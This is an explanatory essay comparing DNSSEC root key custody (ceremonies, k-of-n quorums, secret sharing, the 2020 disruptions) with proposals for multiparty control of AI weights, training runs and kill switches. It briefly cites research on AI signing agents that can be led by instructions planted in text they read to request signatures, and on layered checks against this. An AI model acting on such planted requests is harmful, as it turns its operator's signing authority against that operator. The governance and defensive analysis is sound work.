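# DNSSEC root key custody as a model for multiparty control of AI systems

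## The DNSSEC root key and how it is kept

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS data so that software can detect forged or altered answers. Those signatures trace back to a single private key at the top of the system, the root key, which engineers call the key-signing key (KSK) of the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the naming system, keeps this key offline at two guarded sites in the United States, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates it. Using the key requires several people, some of them volunteers from outside ICANN, to meet in one room and follow a public script while cameras record them.

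Researchers in AI governance have proposed similar controls for the files that make up an AI model, for permission to train large models and for the power to shut systems down. Their usual precedents are nuclear launch controls and multisignature cryptography, in which an action takes effect only after several key holders have signed it. They seldom discuss the root key, although ICANN has run its multiparty custody since 2010 and publishes the rules, scripts and recordings.

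### The root zone and the chain of signatures

The DNS is a tree, and a zone is a part of the tree that one operator manages. The root zone, at the top, lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .jp, and the servers that a computer should ask next for each one. PTI receives and validates change requests from the operators of the top-level domains. Verisign, an American company, then makes the changes and distributes the new version to twelve organisations, which serve it to the public from thirteen named root servers.

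A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these data and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that the data are true or that the signer ought to have signed them. In its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), a public account of its procedures, PTI acknowledges that DNSSEC provides no way to identify the legal entity behind a domain name.

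Most users rely on a resolver, a server run by their internet provider or a public DNS service, to look up names for them. A validating resolver also checks signatures and rejects answers that fail. To look up example.org, it starts from the trust anchor, the public half of the root key, which its software has stored in advance. It fetches the root zone's key set, a short list of the public keys allowed to sign the zone, and checks the list's signature against the trust anchor. It then uses a key from the list to check the root zone's record for .org, which contains a cryptographic fingerprint of .org's key-signing key. The resolver fetches .org's key set, confirms that one of the keys has that fingerprint, and repeats the procedure one level down for example.org. Every key along the way gets its authority from a signature one level up, except the trust anchor, which the resolver accepts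 without one.

### Two keys and two operators

PTI uses the root key to sign only the root zone's key set, which a small group of people gather to do a few times a year. Popular accounts often say that they sign the whole zone. Verisign signs all the other records with its own key, the zone-signing key (ZSK). Many zones split the work between two keys, as Duane Wessels of Verisign explains in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), but the root zone is unusual because separate organisations hold them. There is also a practical reason to use two keys. Replacing the root key is hard because every validating resolver in the world has to update its trust anchor, whereas Verisign can replace the ZSK every three months without resolver operators having to do anything.

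Verisign signs the zone whenever its contents change, in a daily and largely automatic process. In its practice statement, Verisign (2024) commits to signatures that remain valid for 13 to 15 days, and it runs the signing in parallel at two of its own facilities.

| | Root key (KSK) | Zone-signing key (ZSK) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | PTI | Verisign |
| What it signs | The root zone's key set | Every other record in the root zone |
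| When | At a ceremony once a quarter | Daily, and whenever the zone changes |
| Lifetime of a signature | 21 days | 13 to 15 days |
| People needed to activate it | Three of seven outside crypto officers, plus four people who open the room and safes | At least three holders of secret shares, under Verisign's own procedures |
| Network connection | None | Verisign's secured network |
| Replacement | First in 2018; the second scheduled for October 2026 | Every quarter |

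Verisign has its own quorum rule, which requires at least *k* of *n* holders to take part before a protected act can happen. The rule governs activation of the zone-signing key, and after activation the signing runs without a meeting. Verisign alone controls the day-to-day contents of the root zone. The outsiders who attend the ceremonies approve the key that Verisign will use in the coming quarter, but they do not see or approve the records it later signs with that key. Shared control in the root key model therefore applies to the delegation of authority four times a year, not to the daily exercise of it.

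PTI bars anyone with a role in multi-person access to the root key from holding the same kind of role for the zone-signing key, to keep control of the two keys separate.

### A quarter's signatures in advance

The participants need to meet only once a quarter because they prepare the whole quarter's signatures at one meeting. PTI divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days and extends the last slot when the quarter is longer than 90 days. Each slot has its own key set, with a signature that is valid for 21 days. Since a new slot begins every ten days, each signature overlaps with the next by eleven days, which leaves a margin if Verisign is late in switching.

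Verisign gives the signature lifetime as at least 15 days, and PTI gives it as 21. The two figures are compatible, and a signing log reproduced by CircleID shows that the operators use 21 days. In the last quarter of 2022, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October and the second from 11 October to 1 November.

In the first and last slots of the quarter, the key set contains two zone-signing keys. The ninth slot includes the next quarter's key alongside the current one, and the first slot of the new quarter still includes the old one. Resolvers can thus learn a new key before they meet any signature made with it, and they can still check older stored signatures.

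PTI sets outer limits on all this in PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which dates from October of that year. No signature by the root key may be valid for longer than 21 days, and none may expire more than 180 days in the future, although disaster procedures allow PTI to prepare later signatures and hold them back. The ceremony for a given quarter has to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. In 2026 the operators stayed well clear of that deadline. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* and its successors, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* and *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, record meetings on 11 February, 30 April and 12 August, and the fourth meeting followed on 12 November. That works out at between 49 and 62 days of lead time. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the function of ICANN that manages the root zone, and PTI performs it.)

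Signing in advance lets each signature expire after three weeks, which limits the harm a bad one can do, while the officers travel only a few times a year. However, it also means that they approve months of signatures at once. On the standard schedule, the last signature from the November 2026 ceremony expires on 12 April 2027, five months after the ceremony. In the meantime, Verisign picks the right key set for each slot and publishes it without asking the officers again. PTI therefore treats signatures for future key sets as confidential until they are published.

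### A ceremony step by step

The November 2026 meeting was held in Culpeper, Virginia, to approve the zone-signing key for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the script, footage from three audit cameras and the computer logs for download, along with a recording of the live broadcast.

Verisign starts preparing for a ceremony a month or two in advance. It generates a key signing request, a file containing the nine key sets for the coming quarter. Verisign signs each set with its active key, which proves that it holds the private half. It sends the file to IANA over an authenticated connection, and IANA stores it until the ceremony.

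On that day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness first enter the safe room together, since neither can enter alone. Two safe security controllers then open the safes, which contain deposit boxes and the hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that hold the root key and use it without releasing it. The deposit boxes are assigned to the crypto officers, outside volunteers whose credentials help to activate a module. Each module has seven sets of credentials, and three officers must be present before anyone opens a box. Each officer unlocks a box with a physical key they have brought and takes out smart cards in a tamper-evident bag. At least seven people in four roles must therefore cooperate before the root key can sign anything.

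Between ceremonies, each crypto officer carries the key to a box that never leaves the safe room. Some retellings wrongly say that the officers carry pieces of the root key around the world.

The administrator next starts a laptop from a read-only disc and connects it to the module by cable. None of this equipment is connected to an outside network. IANA publishes the laptop's operating system and a fingerprint of the file so that outsiders can inspect the same software. Three officers then insert their cards into the module, one after another, and enter a PIN where the module requires one. Every card has the same PIN, which PTI publishes in its policy, so the protection comes only from possession of the cards. At least three officers must stay in the room while the module is active.

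The signing program reads Verisign's request from a USB drive, checks it and shows the dates and key identifiers of the nine sets. It also shows the file's fingerprint, a 256-bit number (a SHA-256 hash) that changes if even one character of the file is changed. Long numbers are hard to compare by ear, so the program also displays the fingerprint as a list of 32 words, one for each eight bits. In the log that CircleID reproduces, the list begins with "ringbolt", "sardonic" and "preshrunk". After proving their identity and employment, a Verisign representative reads aloud the words for the request that Verisign sent, and the officers and other participants compare them with the screen. The administrator lets the program continue only if the words match.

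An attacker who swapped the file in transit or on IANA's servers would also have to make the representative read out the wrong words. This makes the check strong, and it takes a few minutes. But it would not detect a false key that someone inside Verisign had put into the request before the company computed the fingerprint, because the words would still match.

Once the request is confirmed, the module signs. The log file names from November 2026 record four signing runs, the first at 19:25 and the last at 19:39 UTC. The cryptographic work took about 15 minutes of a session that IANA had scheduled for four and a half hours, and nearly all the remaining time went into opening, checking, witnessing and closing. The operators were replacing the root key that winter and did four runs to have signatures ready for several outcomes, including going forward, extending the current phase and backing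 out. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, about the April 2025 ceremony gives the same reason for preparing alternative sets of signatures. Four officers attended that ceremony, one more than the rule requires. It was the writer's first ceremony in two years as an officer without any exceptions to the script, which suggests that small departures from it are common.

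The program writes the signatures to a new file, the signed key response, and a member of PTI's operations security team takes charge of the USB drive that contains it. IANA usually sends the file to Verisign the next day, and Verisign checks the signatures against the published trust anchor before loading them into its systems. After the signing, the participants in the room deactivate the module, either by shutting it down or by using three officers' cards. PTI prefers to use cards that were not used for the activation, which also shows that those cards work. The cards go back into sealed, numbered bags, the bags into the boxes, and the boxes and modules into the safes.

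### Backups and the second site

ICANN opened the Culpeper site in June 2010 and a second site in El Segundo, California, that July, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The four ceremonies of 2026 alternated between them. Each site holds the root key, redundant working equipment and everything else a ceremony requires, so either can take over from the other. PTI aims to restore essential operations within 48 hours of a disaster and to recover fully at the surviving site within a week.

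If one module at a site fails, staff can restore its contents with the help of the other. In case both are lost, PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key at each site, on smart cards or backup modules depending on the make of the equipment. PTI has split the key that protects these backups into seven shares. Seven further volunteers, the recovery key shareholders, hold one share each, and any five of them can reconstruct the protecting key. They take no part in routine signing, but they keep their shares in tamper-evident bags at widely separated places and prove once a year that they still have them. For the newer make of module, PTI also allows five of the seven crypto officers to reconstruct the protecting key.

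The shares are useless without the encrypted backups, which are kept in a safe that an administrator, a witness and a safe security controller can only access together. These staff cannot decrypt the backups without the shares.

PTI does not explain in either document why recovery requires five people when signing requires three. A plausible reason is that a corrupt group could gain more from recovery. For signing, three crypto officers activate a module for an afternoon in a building that ICANN controls, and the module does not release its key. A group with the protecting key and a backup could in principle load the root key into its own equipment and use it anywhere for as long as resolvers trusted it. Recovery is also rare, so assembling two more people is less of a burden.

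### What a quorum could do with the key

PTI permits the root key to be used only to sign the root zone's key set and to make the self-signatures that prove possession of the key. This rule is procedural. The key can mathematically sign any data, and people who controlled both an active module and the computer beside it could ignore the rule, along with the limits of 21 and 180 days.

The most damaging thing the attackers could sign is a key set containing their own zone-signing key. With that key they could forge records for .org or any other top-level domain, and from there forge answers for any domain name, with signatures that a validating resolver would accept. The signatures would have no effect until the false records reached a resolver. For that, either Verisign and the root server operators would have to publish the records, or the attackers would have to be on the network path between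 a resolver and the root servers and substitute their own replies.

Three crypto officers cannot get even that far on their own, because they need four other people to reach the module. The root key also does not confer many of the powers that people attribute to it. Its holders cannot add or delete a top-level domain, because PTI handles change requests and Verisign edits the zone. They cannot read anyone's traffic, because DNSSEC authenticates answers but does not hide them. They also cannot switch off the internet. If they refused to sign, nothing would happen at first, because Verisign would already have several weeks of signatures. A postponed ceremony does no immediate harm for the same reason. Once the last signature expired, validating resolvers would begin to reject answers.

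The key has authority because the people who run resolvers have installed the trust anchor and left validation switched on. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, warned operators that a validating resolver without the new trust anchor would fail to resolve names from 11 October 2026, the scheduled date of the replacement. A resolver that does not validate would not detect a replacement or misuse of the key. Its users gain nothing from DNSSEC, and an attacker who can intercept their traffic can already deceive them without any signature.

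In artificial intelligence, the nearest counterpart to a secret key is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers produce them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run inference, which means using the trained model to produce output.

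## What a quorum guarantees and how quorums fail

Under a *k*-of-*n* quorum rule, any *k* holders can carry out the protected act, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by staying away. Signing with the root key takes three of a site's seven crypto officers, so five would have to refuse to prevent it. Recovery takes five of the seven shareholders, so three can stop it. The security this provides depends on what each holder has and on whether the holders are likely to fail or conspire together.

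### Four ways to share control of a key

Four different arrangements can produce a quorum rule, and people often confuse them.

In secret sharing, a dealer divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them are enough to rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. To use the secret, the holders must bring *k* shares together in one place, and whoever controls that place then has the whole secret. Unless someone reliably destroys the rebuilt copy, anyone who has it can use the secret again without a quorum.

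Threshold signing avoids this. The holders again have shares of a single key, but each uses their share to compute part of a signature. Only these parts are combined, so the key is never rebuilt, and the result is one ordinary signature. The same approach works for decryption.

In a multisignature arrangement, each holder has a separate, complete key and makes a complete signature. The checking software accepts the act if at least *k* signatures are valid, so it must contain that rule and all *n* public keys. Validating resolvers, by contrast, accept a key set signed by any one trusted key. Adding a second trust anchor therefore gives an attacker another key to target without requiring them to compromise both.

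In quorum-activated hardware, one device stores the complete key, and the holders have credentials that activate the device. The firmware enforces the threshold, which is not a mathematical property of the key, so an attacker who extracted the key would not need any credentials.

PTI uses quorum-activated hardware for signing. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020), an earlier edition of PTI's practice statement, describes what the officers' smart cards hold as activation data, so the cards contain no part of the root key. PTI uses secret sharing only for the key that encrypts the backups. *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025), a draft technical standard, describes this as the usual compromise for DNSSEC keys in devices designed to prevent copying. PTI uses neither threshold signing nor multisignature for the root key.

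In 2008, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration consulted on several options, including a more dispersed design. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* would have given each of several organisations its own share of the root key.

### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. A 2-of-3 split can be worked by hand in arithmetic modulo 11, which uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and returns to 0 after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1.

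Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Each of the three holders receives one of these heights modulo 11, which are 10, 2 and 5.

Any two holders can recover the secret. The first and second holders subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third holders are two steps apart, so their difference, 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, is twice the slope. Halving it gives 3, and the secret is again 7.

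The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the share does not contain the missing information.

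The modulus has to be prime. In arithmetic modulo 10, the second holder's share would be the secret plus twice the slope. Twice any number is even, so the share would reveal whether the secret was odd or even. For a higher threshold *k*, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. A 5-of-7 split uses degree four, and any four shares leave every value of the secret possible. Real systems use a far larger prime.

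The proof covers the mathematics of secret sharing but not the steps people must take to use it. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo et al., 2020) examines those steps and identifies several points where the guarantees can fail. The dealer has seen the secret and must delete it. Holders must make sure they are giving their shares to the right person. The shares usually travel over an encrypted channel, which an attacker with enough computing power might break even though they could not break the scheme itself.

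A dishonest holder can also submit a false share. If the second holder above submits 4 instead of 2, the calculation gives a secret of 5, which doesn't look wrong. The cheat knows the share was too high by 2, so they add 2 to the result and are the only one to learn the real secret. Verifiable secret sharing, a variant that Kacsmar and colleagues describe, prevents this by letting participants check each share against a public commitment.

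PTI has removed the human dealer by having a module generate the key that protects the backups and export it only as shares. The policy forbids any one person or organisation to hold the complete key while it protects a root key in use. When temporary shares travel between the sites to install a new root key, several couriers carry them so that no courier can assemble the protecting key alone. If PTI loses track of a card or backup module in transit, it must treat the new root key as compromised and never use it.

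### The trade-off between loss and collusion

A high threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes absences and lost credentials more damaging. Suppose that each holder is reachable with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A 3-of-7 quorum cannot form if two or fewer holders are reachable, and the probability of that is

0.1⁷ + 7 × 0.9 × 0.1⁶ + 21 × 0.9² × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.02%. If each holder is independently corrupt with a probability of 0.05, a similar sum gives the chance that at least *k* of them are corrupt. Both starting values are only illustrative.

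| Rule | No quorum can form | A corrupt quorum exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Raising the threshold from three of seven to five of seven makes a corrupt quorum about 600 times less likely and a missed quorum about 150 times more likely. This tradeoff suits the root key, which requires three people for routine signing and five for recovery, which is rarely needed. These probabilities apply to a single attempt, so an arrangement that needs frequent renewal will eventually miss a quorum.

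One quorum rule can protect against both loss and collusion better than another. The 5-of-7 rule does better than 3 of 3 in both columns because four extra holders allow both a higher threshold and two absences. However, someone has to find, equip and vet those four people.

If the threshold is half the holders or fewer, two groups with no member in common can also each form a quorum and approve contradictory things. This could happen under a 3-of-7 rule, whereas any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. The risk matters little for the root key because the officers can use it only in two rooms and on announced dates, but it would matter more if the holders could act remotely.

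The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 election and could not decrypt the result. Its voting system, Helios, encrypts the votes, and three election committee members acted as trustees, each holding part of the key material needed to decrypt the tally. IACR (2025) explained in its 21 November announcement that the rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome. The public election page showed that two trustees had submitted their parts, but the third had accidentally and irretrievably lost their private key, so the tally remained unreadable. heise online's *WTF*, a news report on the incident, observed that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than losing access to the result.

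IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. It announced a 2-of-3 rule and a written procedure for trustees, and it replaced the trustee, who had resigned. On the illustrative figures above, the new rule cuts the chance of a missed quorum from 27% to 2.8% but makes a corrupt quorum nearly 60 times more likely. IACR could recover because its members could vote again. If the lost key had protected the only copy of a file, the file would have been lost permanently.

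### When holders fail together

The figures in the table assume that holders are absent or corrupted independently of one another. A single common cause can be a greater risk than all the independent failures combined. For example, if there is also a 1% chance of an event that keeps all the holders at home, the chance that a 3-of-7 quorum cannot form rises from 0.02% to about 1%, and recruiting more holders barely reduces it.

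Ties between holders raise the risk of collusion in the same way. Suppose three of the seven holders share an employer or a government that could compel all three at once, and there is a 5% chance that it does. Under 3 of 7, the probability of a corrupt quorum is then about 5%, compared with 0.38% for independent holders. Under 5 of 7, it is only about 0.07%, because the three would still need two accomplices, but this is more than 100 times the probability for independent holders.

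PTI guards against a shared employer by choosing crypto officers from separate organisations that have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Shared jurisdiction is harder to avoid. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), three of the seven outside representatives for the Culpeper site were based in the United States in April 2020. Three is a full signing quorum, and both sites are in the United States. The 0.38% probability does not apply to a group like this, although being based in the same country does not make its members corrupt or politically dependent.

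Holders can be fully independent and still rely on the same supplier. The root key's operators once bought all their modules from a single manufacturer, partly because no other viable product had the highest security certification. IANA reported in a notice of 13 April 2023, reproduced in the forum thread *DNS security and key ceremonies*, that this manufacturer was leaving the business without a successor product. The modules could not transfer a private key to another vendor's device, so the existing root key had to stay on a discontinued product at both sites, however many officers were available. PTI revised its policy in March 2024 to allow two makes of module side by side.

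### The root ceremonies of 2020

The root key's custodians had two serious availability problems in the first half of 2020. In February they had the people but could not reach the equipment. In April the people could not travel to the equipment, which was ready for use.

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo were preparing to upgrade the lock on one of the safes. The lock indicated that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not retract. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay the next day and named the complete replica site in Culpeper as a fallback. According to *Root KSK Management in 2020* by Kim Davies (2020), who heads both IANA's services and PTI, a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill through the lock assembly, and the drilling triggered further anti-burglary mechanisms. The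 staff also worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the work was finished. On 15 February, Davies (2020) reported on a public mailing list that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start around midnight UTC, four days late.

Internet users noticed nothing, because Verisign already had signatures for the rest of the quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) puts a late ceremony or a shortage of officers in the middle of three severity levels and reserves the highest for the loss or compromise of the root key. Even if staff discovered at a ceremony that the key was gone, Verisign would have signatures for at least 33 more days.

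The pandemic could outlast that margin. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April. On 31 March, Davies (2020) told DNS operators in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that he was not highly confident of assembling the normal quorum, since some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. If nobody signed, validation would begin to fail in July.

ICANN's Board approved a sequence of four options on 16 April. The first was the normal ceremony. The second relied on the three US-based representatives for Culpeper, but only two of them could come on the planned date, and a new date would have left no margin if anyone fell ill. The third was a ceremony in El Segundo with only staff from the Los Angeles area. The last resort was to stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off validation. ICANN expected a high risk that this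 would cause widespread outages and a fatal loss of trust in DNSSEC.

ICANN went ahead with the third option on the original date. Four of the seven representatives each sent their credentials to a different staff member in Los Angeles and took part by video, where they could interrupt. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says seven people were in the facility, and according to Davies all of them worked for ICANN or PTI. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that they produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, through the first quarter of 2021. ICANN kept the later signatures and released them to Verisign quarter by quarter. In December the Board authorised the same approach for 2021. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) again provided for nine months of signatures, which would postpone the following ceremony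 until the last quarter of 2021.

The modified ceremony kept DNSSEC running, but it weakened the quorum in two ways. On the standard schedule, the last signatures from April 2020 expired almost a year after the ceremony, so the representatives had approved far more in advance than usual. More importantly, a module counts credentials but cannot check who inserted them. It still required three of the seven credentials, but ICANN staff performed every role in the room, and the independent check that day came from people watching a video feed.

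Dispersing the holders had made collusion difficult, but it also hindered them from meeting during a pandemic. Davies calls such dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat. His possible reforms include keeping a standby key at a different facility and relying more on logical sharing instead of physical travel.

ICANN can act without the officers' cooperation if necessary. Their cards are in boxes inside ICANN's safes, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) sets out what staff should do if the officers cannot attend. Staff first try to reschedule. If time is short, they may ask the officers to send their physical keys, and failing that, they may drill the boxes open on camera and document the event with signed statements. By 2020, staff had already drilled open the boxes of two representatives who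 had resigned. Five officers therefore have a veto under normal procedure, but the operator could override it by opening the boxes.

Davies explains that the designers were primarily concerned with undetected access, because ICANN can replace the root key once it knows that somebody has misused it. The outside officers, numbered bags and cameras make it very hard for ICANN to use the key secretly, but ICANN could still physically use it without permission.

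### What a quorum cannot prevent

Even a quorum of honest and independent holders cannot protect against faulty hardware. If a module generated predictable keys, or if its firmware contained a hidden way around the threshold, three officers would activate it without noticing. Kacsmar and colleagues leave compromised hardware and operating systems out of their analysis because the details differ too much between systems. Independent laboratories test the root key's modules against a US government standard, which reduces this risk but means the officers must trust the laboratories. An attacker could also bypass the modules by breaking the signature algorithm and computing the private key from the public one. IANA lists a broken algorithm among the reasons for an emergency replacement of the root key.

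The script and the software are also common points of failure. The officers see the signing request only on a laptop screen, so a malicious program could display the expected fingerprint while sending different data to the module. Publishing the software guards against this only if somebody outside the room examines it.

Additional signers also do little to catch a mistake that is hidden from all of them. If three officers checked a request independently and each had a 10% chance of overlooking an error, all three would overlook it once in a thousand cases. But if they all rely on the same display and it is wrong, the second and third approvals add almost nothing. Officers comparing the list of words at a root ceremony will not notice a wrong key that Verisign itself included, no matter how many of them there are. People asked to approve an AI company's software from its fingerprint would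 have the same problem.

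## The argument from the root key to AI, premise by premise

Proposals for sharing control of AI differ in what they would lock and in the precedents they cite. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested modifying AI chips so that a large training run starts only after every party has signed it. They cited multisignature cryptography and permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Belfield (2025), a co-author of that paper, compared such approval to distributing a veto in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, as part of a plan modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures whose rules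 a quorum of states could set, and they compared AI's effect on international security with that of nuclear technology. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes letting the rules that govern an AI system take effect only if M of N authorised people sign them, as in a parliamentary majority vote. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses models that can be trained or run only if all parties agree, such as a model that several investors pay for together. A forum proposal, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, would encrypt an AI system and give shares of the key to anonymous holders, and it contrasts this with an ordinary kill switch, which could be stolen.

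Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the proposals for multiparty approval of training runs and likened them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He rated the idea speculative because nobody has built a prototype. He also listed open questions, including who selects the signatories and what happens when one does not respond.

No published text appears to argue explicitly from DNSSEC to AI. The closest is a 2026 BTW Media essay on root key rollovers, which applies the root key's rehearsals, witnesses and quorums to other risky changes in internet registries but does not mention AI. CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* compares the two fields and observes that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas AI has no root. However, it discusses institutions rather than key custody. The argument below is therefore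 a reconstruction based on how the root key works.

### Authenticity, secrecy and permission

The root key protects authenticity. Anyone may read the root zone, and the signatures let a resolver detect a forged copy. A key that encrypts a model's weights protects secrecy, because the file is unusable without the key. A key that signs operating licences controls permission to use a chip. These licences are time-limited, and a chip without a current one slows down or stops, so its owner may have every file needed for a job and still be unable to run it.

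Petrie and colleagues' enclosures would keep weights secret by encrypting them before they left, possibly so that only particular other devices could decrypt them. The enclosures could also require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require several countries to authorise restricting computation, either by revoking a licence or by throttling a chip remotely.

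A custody arrangement that works for one of these purposes can fail for another, even with the same holders and quorum. Suppose a developer copied the root ceremony exactly and had three of seven officers sign the file containing a model's weights. The signature would confirm that the file was authentic, but it wouldn't prevent someone who stole the file from running the model.

Suppose the developer encrypted the weights instead and required three of seven officers to approve decryption. This would stop a thief who had only the encrypted file. But if the officers approved decryption for a one-week test and the tester kept the decrypted copy, the officers could not end the test by refusing to meet again. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body decides whether to release a key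 for use elsewhere. It acknowledges a similar limit, that locking can delay deployment but does not prevent misuse by insiders after training.

A signature like those on the root zone would also work poorly as a permit for a training run, because it can be reused. Any number of resolvers can check the same root signature for 21 days, so a few people in a room can serve the whole internet. The holder of a similar permit could copy it to a second data centre and start a second run. To prevent this, the permit would have to specify the run, the machines and the period, and the chips would have to detect whether it had already been used.

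Losing the key also has different effects in each case. If the root key were destroyed, everyone could still read the root zone and ICANN could introduce a new key. If the only key to a set of encrypted weights were destroyed, the weights would be lost unless another copy existed. If a licensing key were destroyed, the chips would run until their licences expired and then stop.

### Six premises

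The argument from precedent is that multiparty custody has worked for the root key since 2010, so it should also work for an AI use that resembles the root key in the relevant ways. Six features of the root key seem to matter most:

1. The protected act is rare.
2. What the holders approve is small, and the people present can check it.
3. The secret stays in its hardware, and what leaves the hardware is safe to copy.
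4. Replacing the key repairs a failure.
5. Machines elsewhere reject anything that lacks the signature.
6. The holders have no discretion over content and little to gain by cheating.

The root key is used rarely because Verisign does the daily signing with a separate key. Without that division, PTI would need a ceremony at least once a day. In *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, NLnet Labs, a Dutch developer of DNS software, explains that keeping a key off the network makes it safer but requires people to gather periodically to use it. If each of seven holders is reachable with a probability of 0.9, a 3-of-7 quorum that meets four times a year has about a 0.07% chance of missing a meeting in a given year. If it met daily, the chance would be about 6%, even if the holders stayed as reachable. Operators would be tempted to leave the module activated between meetings, which would make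 the quorum a formality. BTW Media warns that requiring safes and witnesses to correct a contact email address would exhaust people's attention and turn the controls into parody.

The material that the officers approve at a root ceremony is also unusually easy to check. The participants only have to establish that the zone-signing key came from Verisign, and a Verisign employee is there to confirm it. They do not have to decide whether the key is wise or fair, because it is a long number with no meaning of its own. Outsiders can also follow the work as it happens. A photograph in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) shows ICANN staff working in an inner secure zone while the witnesses look on.

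If the holders could not check what they were approving, their approval would show only that a request had reached them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that sign software changes and documents for their operators. Keeping the signing key in a hardware device prevents an agent from leaking it, but once a signing session is open, the device cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in text the agent read. Sambrook and Sovio added five layers of checks in front of the device to admit only requests consistent with what the operator had committed to beforehand. A system needs both key protection and request checks, because neither makes up for a failure of the other.

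The root key stays in the module during a ceremony, and Verisign will eventually publish the signatures that leave it, so a thief would gain almost nothing from a copy of those signatures. A quorum would give much weaker protection if the valuable thing itself had to come out. For example, a company might require three directors to open the safe that contains a secret recipe, but a cook who has read the recipe can use it again without them.

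ICANN can repair the loss or theft of the root key by replacing it, because a stolen key is useful only while resolvers trust it. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would also replace the signature algorithm, moving from RSA to a method based on elliptic curves. Replacing a stolen key limits the damage, although anyone who typed a password into a forged website before the change has still given it away. The root key's designers could therefore concentrate on detecting misuse. If nothing could be repaired, detecting a theft would help far less, and the custodians would have to put more of their effort into preventing one.

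The officers' signatures would have no effect if resolvers accepted unsigned answers as readily as signed ones. The organisations that run validating resolvers have good reason to leave the signature check on, because it protects their own users. This makes the root key easier to enforce than many other controls. Copy-protected software also contains a check, but the computer's owner may want to remove it. A rule that machines enforce is more fragile when it restrains the people who control those machines.

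The crypto officers do not choose Verisign's key or the contents of the zone. They would also gain little from cheating, because they would need several accomplices and ICANN could then replace the key. BTW Media distinguishes dividing the capability to act from dividing the judgement about whether to act. The root key mainly requires dividing the capability, since the officers seldom have anything to judge.

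A position with real discretion would attract lobbying, bribery and threats. If the higher stakes raised each holder's probability of being corrupt from 5% to 20%, the chance of a corrupt 3-of-7 quorum would rise from 0.38% to about 15%, even with the same rule and equipment. Honest holders can cause problems too. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that multiparty control could give every veto holder enormous power, and that well-intentioned vetoes have blocked desirable progress in other fields.

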